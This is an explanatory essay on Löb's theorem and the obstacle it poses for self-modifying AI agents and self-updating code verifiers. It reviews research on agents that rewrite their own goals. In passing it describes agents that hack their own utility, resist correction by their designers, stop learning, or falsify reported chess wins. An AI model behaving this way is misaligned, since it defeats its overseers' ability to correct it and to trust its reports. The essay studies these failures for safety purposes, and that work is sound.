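Let T be a system of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □X for "T proves X". The statement □X → X then means "if T proves X, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if it also proves X itself. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, equivalent to "if T proves L, then X".

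1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves that it has proved L. Combining this with what L means, T proves X. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □L → □X.
2. By assumption, T proves □X → X. Together with step 1, this gives □L → X.
3. That is exactly what L means, so T has now proved L.
4. T can confirm that it has a proof of L, so it proves □L. With step 2, it proves X.

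If X is the false statement 0 = 1, then □X → X means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. A Gödel machine with consistent axioms therefore can't prove the assumption that Schmidhuber's theorem depends on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what Löb's theorem implies for self-modifying agents in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose verifier A reasons in the formal theory T and adopts a successor only after proving that the successor never approves harmful code. The candidate successor, B, also reasons in T and approves code only after proving it harmless. To adopt B, A has to prove, for any piece of code, that if T proves the code harmless, it is harmless. By Löb's theorem, A could do this only if T proved every piece of code harmless,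 including harmful code. If A is consistent and reliable, it therefore has to reject B, even though B applies the same rules.

A can still check any single proof that B produces, but it can't approve all of B's future proofs in advance, as it would need to do to replace itself with B. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes the same point about a machine that rewrites its code. Such a machine can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound.

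The obvious repair is to give A an additional axiom stating that whatever T proves is true, which would let A trust B. But B lacks this axiom, so it could trust only a successor with a still weaker system. Reasoning power would therefore shrink with each generation. If the first verifier starts with five such axioms, stacked one on another, the sixth generation has none left.

### Proposed ways round the obstacle

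*Paradoxes of rational agency* reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. It also mentions restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A team could permanently fix the proof checker and let updates change only how the verifier searches for proofs. Because the same checker would examine every proof, the verifier wouldn't need to trust its successor's logic, but the logic could never improve.

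Other approaches change the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem assumes that whenever T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable. It also assumes that T can prove this fact about itself, and can prove that whatever follows from provable statements is provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief share these properties and become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. It proposes two alternative logics that avoid the problem.

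A third approach uses probabilistic reasoning instead of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't arise for agents that reason probabilistically. They study when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent has no motive to change them over time. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan at once, and it assumes that the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Under that assumption, every plan that includes self-modification has an equally good alternative with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself.

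Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that fixes everything in advance doesn't need to trust a later version of itself. They want results for agents that can't predict what their successors will do. A team adopting a new verifier is in the same situation. Their theorem for an agent that makes each decision separately assumes that good individual decisions fit together into a good plan, and they admit that the agent's trust in itself then comes mainly from this assumption. They present the results as mathematical sketches.

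The obstacle matters less for today's verifiers than it may seem. A language model that reviews a checklist doesn't prove anything, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from approving its successor, but its approval carries no guarantee. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that even a proof, if it is about the outside world, rests on assumed probabilities and is therefore no more reliable than a statistical estimate based on the same assumptions. On this view, only proofs in pure mathematics avoid the problem. A verifier could use them to check whether a sorting program always sorts, but not whether an answer is helpful.

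### Should the old criteria or the new ones judge a change?

All these results assume a standard by which one version is better than another. When the criteria themselves change, at least two standards are possible. To compare them, suppose a code reviewer examines 100 stored pieces of code, of which 60 are good. It wrongly rejects ten good pieces that use an unfamiliar library and judges the other 90 correctly. The team considers two changes to the reviewer's checklist.

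| Checklist | Agreement with the old verdicts | Agreement with its own verdicts | Agreement with the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old one | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Allow the library | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Accept everything | 50 | 100 | 60 |

Leaving the checklist unchanged always scores best against the old verdicts, so the mistake about the library becomes permanent. Scoring each checklist against its own verdicts gives them all a perfect score, including the one that accepts everything. The correction improves the score only when checklists are scored against the labels.

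In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compare the choices of three types of agent that can change their own utility function (how they rate outcomes) or policy (how they act).

| Agent | Rates the future by | Expects its future actions to follow | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either policy | Adopts a utility function that is always satisfied |
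| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Is indifferent to changes and may harm itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its modified policy | Makes only harmless changes, but resists correction |

Their example is an agent that gets a reward for winning at chess and discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. If the hedonistic agent values each step at 0.9 times the one before, it gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from this change, the highest total possible, whether or not it wins any games. The realistic agent rates the same change by the number of games it would win afterwards. It would probably win fewer if any result satisfied it, so it leaves its utility function alone.

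Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy keeps acting optimally by its original utility function, however many times it modifies itself. The agent wouldn't switch to a policy that would act worse in some situation that might arise, because keeping its current policy would have a higher expected value. The theorem improves on earlier work such as *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which defined an agent that would not change its utility function, but only by requiring it to modify itself only for a strict gain. Similarly, Schmidhuber's machine may change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

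The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent has to act optimally and know the consequences of every change, and neither its beliefs nor its utility function may depend on the changes it makes. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the original utility function captures what the designers want. Even then, the theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the evidence. The realistic chess agent keeps its goal of getting rewards for winning, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

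Self-updating verifiers don't meet these assumptions, but some of them resemble the three agents. An update rule that maximises the score the new verifier will give is hedonistic, and we would expect it to collapse into always answering yes, as in Dash and colleagues' experiments. Repeated retraining resembles the ignorant agent, because it picks the best parameters for the latest data without accounting for how they will change the next data. A gate that compares every new version with the original criteria is close to the realistic agent.

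Everitt and colleagues acknowledge disadvantages of realistic agents. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will resist correction. If the utility function is designed to change as the agent learns, the agent has a reason to stop learning, because a future version with different goals would serve its current goals less well. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers utility in the short run.

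A self-updating verifier that rated changes by its current criteria would rate switching off the procedure that updates its checklist above keeping it. It would also stop randomly accepting outputs it normally rejects, because nearly every such acceptance is a mistake by its current criteria. Its wrong rejections would then persist.

The old criteria are still reasonable for judging changes that aren't meant to alter the standard. A shorter checklist that gives the same verdicts at half the cost, for example, would pass. Other changes can be judged against the labels in the invented example, but those labels also reflect a standard, which someone may propose to change. When the company that wrote software for websites starts selling it for medical devices, a reviewer that puts safety before speed will do worse when judged by the old labels, but would automatically pass if new labels were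 written to match its verdicts. Everitt and colleagues point out that protecting a utility function from modification helps little if it was bad to begin with, but they don't try to settle where a good standard comes from.
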